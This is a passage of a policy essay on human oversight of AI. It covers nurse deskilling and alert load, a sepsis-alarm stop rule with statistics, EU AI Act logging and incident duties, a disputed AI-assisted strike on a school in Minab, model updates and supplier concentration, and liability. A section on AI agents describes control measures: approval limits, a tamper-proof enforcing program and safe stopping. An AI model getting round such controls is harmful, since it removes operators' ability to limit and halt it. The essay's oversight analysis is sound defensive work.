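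People who rely on a system for long enough may also lose the skill they need to supervise it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. The hospital can keep its nurses in practice by having them judge old records without the alarm a few times a year, which puts no patients at risk.

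### Time and authority to disagree

At the alarm's original threshold, nurses would answer 1,350 alerts a year. If each takes 15 minutes, including a visit to the patient, that comes to about 338 staff hours, about 70% of them spent on false alerts. The lower threshold on surgical wards would raise the total to 1,655 alerts and 414 hours, with 75% of those hours spent on false alerts.

Alerts take only about a quarter of one full-time nurse's hours each year, but they don't arrive evenly. The hospital averages 1.5 alerts per eight-hour shift. Even if they came at random, a shift with four or more would occur about once every five days. Those alerts would take at least an hour of nursing time, perhaps on a night when two nurses are looking after 30 patients. The hospital should plan for the busiest shifts and name a colleague who takes over when alerts pile up.

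Nurses need the authority to override an alert as much as they need time. If the hospital's protocol requires a blood test after every alert, a nurse who thinks an alert is false can't act on that judgement. If nurses have to justify each override to a manager but never have to justify following an alert, they will soon learn that following alerts is safer for them. The protocol should let a nurse dismiss an alert after checking the patient and recording a short reason, and should require the same check and reason when a nurse follows one.

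### Whether human oversight is a safeguard at all

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that rules like Article 14 can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. He argues that such policies also do harm, because they make it acceptable for governments to use faulty algorithms that a person supposedly checks, and they shift the blame for failures from the agency and its supplier to that person. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to provide experimental evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review this evidence and reject the plan.

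Others think oversight can work if organisations design it properly. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that effective supervisors need the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux assumes that supervisors may be incompetent or have bad motives, so he borrows safeguards from democratic institutions, such as limited terms of office and decisions by more than one person.

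Even with these replies, much of Green's case holds, since most supervisors in the policies he reviewed would not meet such conditions. But his objection is stronger for some systems than others. A caseworker who reads a fraud score has little to compare it with, and may never learn whether a refused applicant was honest. A nurse can take the patient's temperature again and will often know the diagnosis within days. The benefits authority should therefore accept Green's burden of proof in full, and count a caseworker's review as a safeguard only after a test with planted errors has shown that caseworkers catch them.

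### The strike on a school in Minab

A disputed military case shows how hard it can be to establish whether supervision failed. The AI Act exempts military systems, but much the same questions about supervision apply to them.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) gives a figure of 123 children. US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from radar, satellites, drones and other sources into one picture of the battlefield and generates options for attack, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Arms Control Association). With its help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours,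 an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people may have reviewed targets at the same time, so we can't tell from this average how long anyone spent on the school.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and press reports about the cause differ. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased review that reportedly names outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system as contributing factors. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the site was military unless they compared recent images with earlier ones. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*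 cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and military systems that did not exchange information.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly part of Maven at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Lawfare also argues that the problem is the Defense Department rather than the use of AI in targeting.

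These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because an outdated file can mislead both software and the person who approves its proposal. Amodei's point that a human decides is therefore only partly reassuring. A reviewer who sees only the file behind a proposal can't correct the file's errors, just as the grid's blocking device can't catch an error caused by a sensor it shares with the controller. Whether this happened at Minab will remain uncertain at least until the Pentagon publishes its evidence. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whoever made the decision.

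A nurse who checks an alert against the same six-hour-old pulse reading that triggered it has not checked it independently. The hospital should require a new reading before anyone dismisses or follows an alert.

### Logs, incident reports and drift

Supervisors see one case at a time, so the hospital needs records to detect gradual changes. For every patient, the log should contain the readings the alarm used, the software version, the score, and any alert. For each alert, it should also show who answered, when, and what they did. The AI Act will require deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for a hospital, because a family may bring a claim years after a death. The hospital should ask its lawyers how long families have to bring such claims and whether data-protection law lets it keep the logs for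 that long.

Some warning signs appear within days. With 1,655 alerts a year, the hospital should see about 32 a week, and chance alone would very rarely produce fewer than 15 or more than 48. A week outside that range may mean that a laboratory has changed its units or that a data connection has failed. Because about three in four alerts are false, a ward where nurses dismiss almost none is probably not checking them, and one where they dismiss nearly all is probably ignoring real cases.

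The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

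A provider can send an incomplete report of a serious incident first and complete it later. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)).

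For the sepsis alarm, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of laws that protect basic rights. If a patient dies after the alarm fails, the supplier has to report it under medical-device law, which has similar deadlines. A single missed patient may not look like a malfunction under either law, because an alarm that detects 80% of septic patients misses one in five even when it works as promised. The hospital can't tell from one death whether the alarm has got worse, so it has to count how many septic patients the alarm misses.

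### A rule for stopping the alarm

The board should decide before launch how many missed patients would make it suspend the alarm. Otherwise, staff who have grown used to the alarm will find a reason to wait for another quarter's figures. The rule can be based on the hospital's claim that the alarm detects at least 80% of septic patients:

1. The hospital expects 500 septic patients a year, or 125 a quarter. At a miss rate of 20%, the alarm would miss 25 of them.
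2. The number varies by chance. Its standard deviation is √(125 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 4.5.
3. Three standard deviations above 25 is 38.4, so the hospital suspends the alarm if it misses 39 or more.

If the alarm still performed as promised, this would happen in only about one quarter in 500. The miss rate in the silent trial was 16% after the board lowered the surgical threshold, but the rule uses 20% because that is the highest rate the board promised to allow. The limit has to change if the number of septic patients differs from 125. With 150 septic patients in a bad winter, it would be 45.

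A rule that rarely stops a good alarm can be slow to stop a bad one, so the board can add a second, lower limit of 34, about two standard deviations above 25, that would trigger an investigation.

| True miss rate | Expected misses per quarter | Chance of 34 or more | Chance of 39 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 37.5 | 78% | 42% |
| 40% | 50 | over 99% | 98% |

If the miss rate doubled, the hospital would almost certainly suspend the alarm after one quarter. If it rose to 30%, the hospital would probably keep the alarm running, even though it would miss 12 or 13 more patients each quarter than promised. The board should therefore also suspend the alarm after two quarters in a row with 34 or more misses. It should also count surgical patients separately, though there are so few of them that only a large change will show up quickly.

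### Finding the patients the alarm missed

The count is only as accurate as the search for missed patients, and that search must not rely on the alarm. If doctors reviewed only the patients it flagged, they would find no misses. Randomly sampling unflagged patients' records isn't practical on its own, because only about one in 100 of these patients has sepsis, so a review of 200 records would find about two cases.

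Reviewers can start with unflagged patients who had a blood culture, received strong antibiotics, moved to intensive care or died. They should judge these records without seeing the alarm's scores, using the definition of sepsis from the silent trial. A small random sample of the remaining unflagged patients would show roughly how many cases this search overlooks. If nurses take the alarm's silence as a sign that a patient is well, they may order fewer blood cultures, and reviewers will then see fewer of the missed cases. The hospital therefore also has to watch for a fall in cultures among unflagged patients after launch, which would be a reason to distrust a low count of missed cases.

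### What happens when someone stops it

The hospital should suspend the alarm at once, without waiting for a quarterly count, if it attaches alerts to the wrong patients, if someone has tampered with it, or if it has received an unapproved update. One named person on every shift needs the authority to do this without asking a manager. If the hospital has reason to think the alarm presents a risk as the law defines it, Article 26 will also require the hospital to suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

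Suspending an alarm that misses 39 of 125 septic patients also means losing its detection of the other 86. Patients are better off without it only if the replacement does at least as well. The board should therefore decide in advance what replaces the alarm, such as the simple scorecard and a nursing round every four hours, and where the extra staff come from. Restarting the alarm should be harder than stopping it, because someone first has to find the cause of the problem, correct it and show on recent records that the alarm is back within its limits.

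### When an update makes a new system

Providers update software often, and a trial of version 4.1 may provide little evidence about version 4.2. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that describes its retraining in advance, and has it assessed, can retrain the system without a new assessment.

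To illustrate the difficulty, Ferrario describes a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, its provider retrains it on new hospital data for about a month, adds fairness rules and changes the explanations. The hospital's engineers also modify it. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

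Ferrario treats this as a question of whether the system is still the same one. On this view, it is the same as long as its technical function, the commitments that define when it works properly, and how well it meets them overall stay constant. The triage system's new fairness rules and explanations changed its commitments, so it became a new system, even though its accuracy held steady, unless the provider had planned for those changes in advance. To avoid a new assessment after every small fluctuation, Ferrario suggests combining accuracy, safety and other properties into a few broad levels and considering reassessment when the system drops a level.

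Attention to commitments is useful because it prevents a supplier from pointing to stable accuracy and ignoring everything else it changed. Combining the properties into one level is riskier. Ferrario accepts that a temporary fall in one property can be tolerable if others remain high, but better explanations don't help surgical patients if the alarm no longer detects them. The board should set a minimum for each property and treat any fall below it as a reason to reassess.

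Ferrario finds no test in the Act for whether two listed high-risk systems on sale at the same time count as the same system. If two authorities use the same benefits tool under different brand names and one discovers that it counts some incomes twice, the other may never hear of it. Buyers should ask suppliers which other products use the same model, and require them to warn of a failure in any of these products.

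For the alarm, the hospital can match its checks to the change:

| Change in the alarm | Check before use |
|---|---|
| New wording on the screen | A short test with nurses, if it affects how they read an alert |
| Retraining within agreed limits | Both versions on the same old records, with results by group |
| New model or new inputs | A new silent trial, and a decision on whether the law requires reassessment |
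| Use on the children's ward | A full assessment for the new purpose |

Running both versions on the same records is quick and can reveal small differences in performance. Suppose version 4.1 detected 420 of 500 septic patients and version 4.2 detects 400. If the versions had been tested on different patients, this gap could easily be due to chance. When the patients are the same, the board can examine the cases where the versions disagree. If version 4.2 misses 40 patients whom version 4.1 detected, and detects 20 whom version 4.1 missed, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 100 times. The comparison is fair only if the supplier has not used these records to train the new version.

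### Many systems, few suppliers

An update can also come from a company with which the hospital has no contract. Many products now run on a model that another company supplies over the internet and can change or withdraw. Pendleton and colleagues warn that AI investment is concentrated in a handful of private companies, and compare this with cloud computing, where several large outages have shown the danger of relying on a few suppliers. If hundreds of hospitals use the same model, one faulty update can affect them all on the same day, and a neighbouring hospital can't help because its alarm has failed too.

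AI helps to run the power grid, but it also needs data centres, which depend on power, water and telecommunications. If the grid controller uses a model in a distant data centre, a blackout could cut off the system meant to limit it. The operator should therefore keep everything it needs for safe operation on its own site, with its own power supply.

Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. They want safeguards now, before it becomes too difficult and expensive to make changes. A buyer can ask for a fixed model version, notice of changes and a copy of its data in a usable form. The buyer should also practise working without the supplier, because a contractual right to leave is of little use if nobody remembers how to do the job.

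### Agents that act without step-by-step approval

An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal, often without asking permission for each one. Sheh and Stanley suggest using agents with tested and verified guardrails to respond to cyberattacks. Suppose the grid operator uses one to disconnect infected computers, and it takes 600 actions a day. At 30 seconds each, a person would need five hours a day to approve them all. Thirty seconds is also too short to work out what an unfamiliar command will do, so the person would soon approve everything.

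The operator can supervise the agent better by limiting what it may do. For example, the operator could let the agent disconnect office laptops on its own but require approval before it touches equipment that controls the grid. If ten actions a day need approval, a person can spend five minutes reviewing each one and finish in under an hour. A separate program that the agent can't change should enforce these limits, keep the log and stop the agent if it disconnects more than a set number of machines in an hour.

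A stop button is also harder to design for an agent than for the sepsis alarm, because stopping the agent halfway through a task might leave a control-room computer disconnected but not yet replaced. Article 14 requires the system to halt in a safe state, so the operator needs to test, before an attack, how staff would undo the agent's last actions and how long that would take.

### Who answers for harm

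If the alarm misses a patient who then dies, the family may have claims against the supplier, the hospital or both. The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. The family has to show that the alarm was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that the supplier was careless. Courts can order the supplier to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely.

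One missed patient doesn't prove a defect in an alarm whose supplier openly promised to detect only 80% of cases. Records of 39 misses in a quarter would be much stronger evidence, and would raise the question of why the hospital kept using the alarm. Claims against the hospital depend mainly on national law, and usually on whether it took reasonable care. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made such fault-based claims over AI easier to bring.

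The directive covers death, injury and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. A family that loses its rent money because of the benefits tool would therefore have to appeal the decision or sue the authority under other laws.

Legal responsibility is of little use if nobody can trace the fault. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a person. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system failed. Ståhl and Romani, who write for Europe's trade unions, argue that those who design, make and deploy such systems, rather than the workers who use them, must answer for the new risks.

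Workers often get the blame anyway, because they were the last people who could have prevented the accident. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A nurse who ignores a patient's obvious symptoms because the alarm is silent does bear some responsibility. But the board knew that the alarm would miss dozens of septic patients a year, and it set the number of nurses on the ward. It should put in writing that a nurse who followed the protocol will not be disciplined for a miss that the board had accepted in advance.
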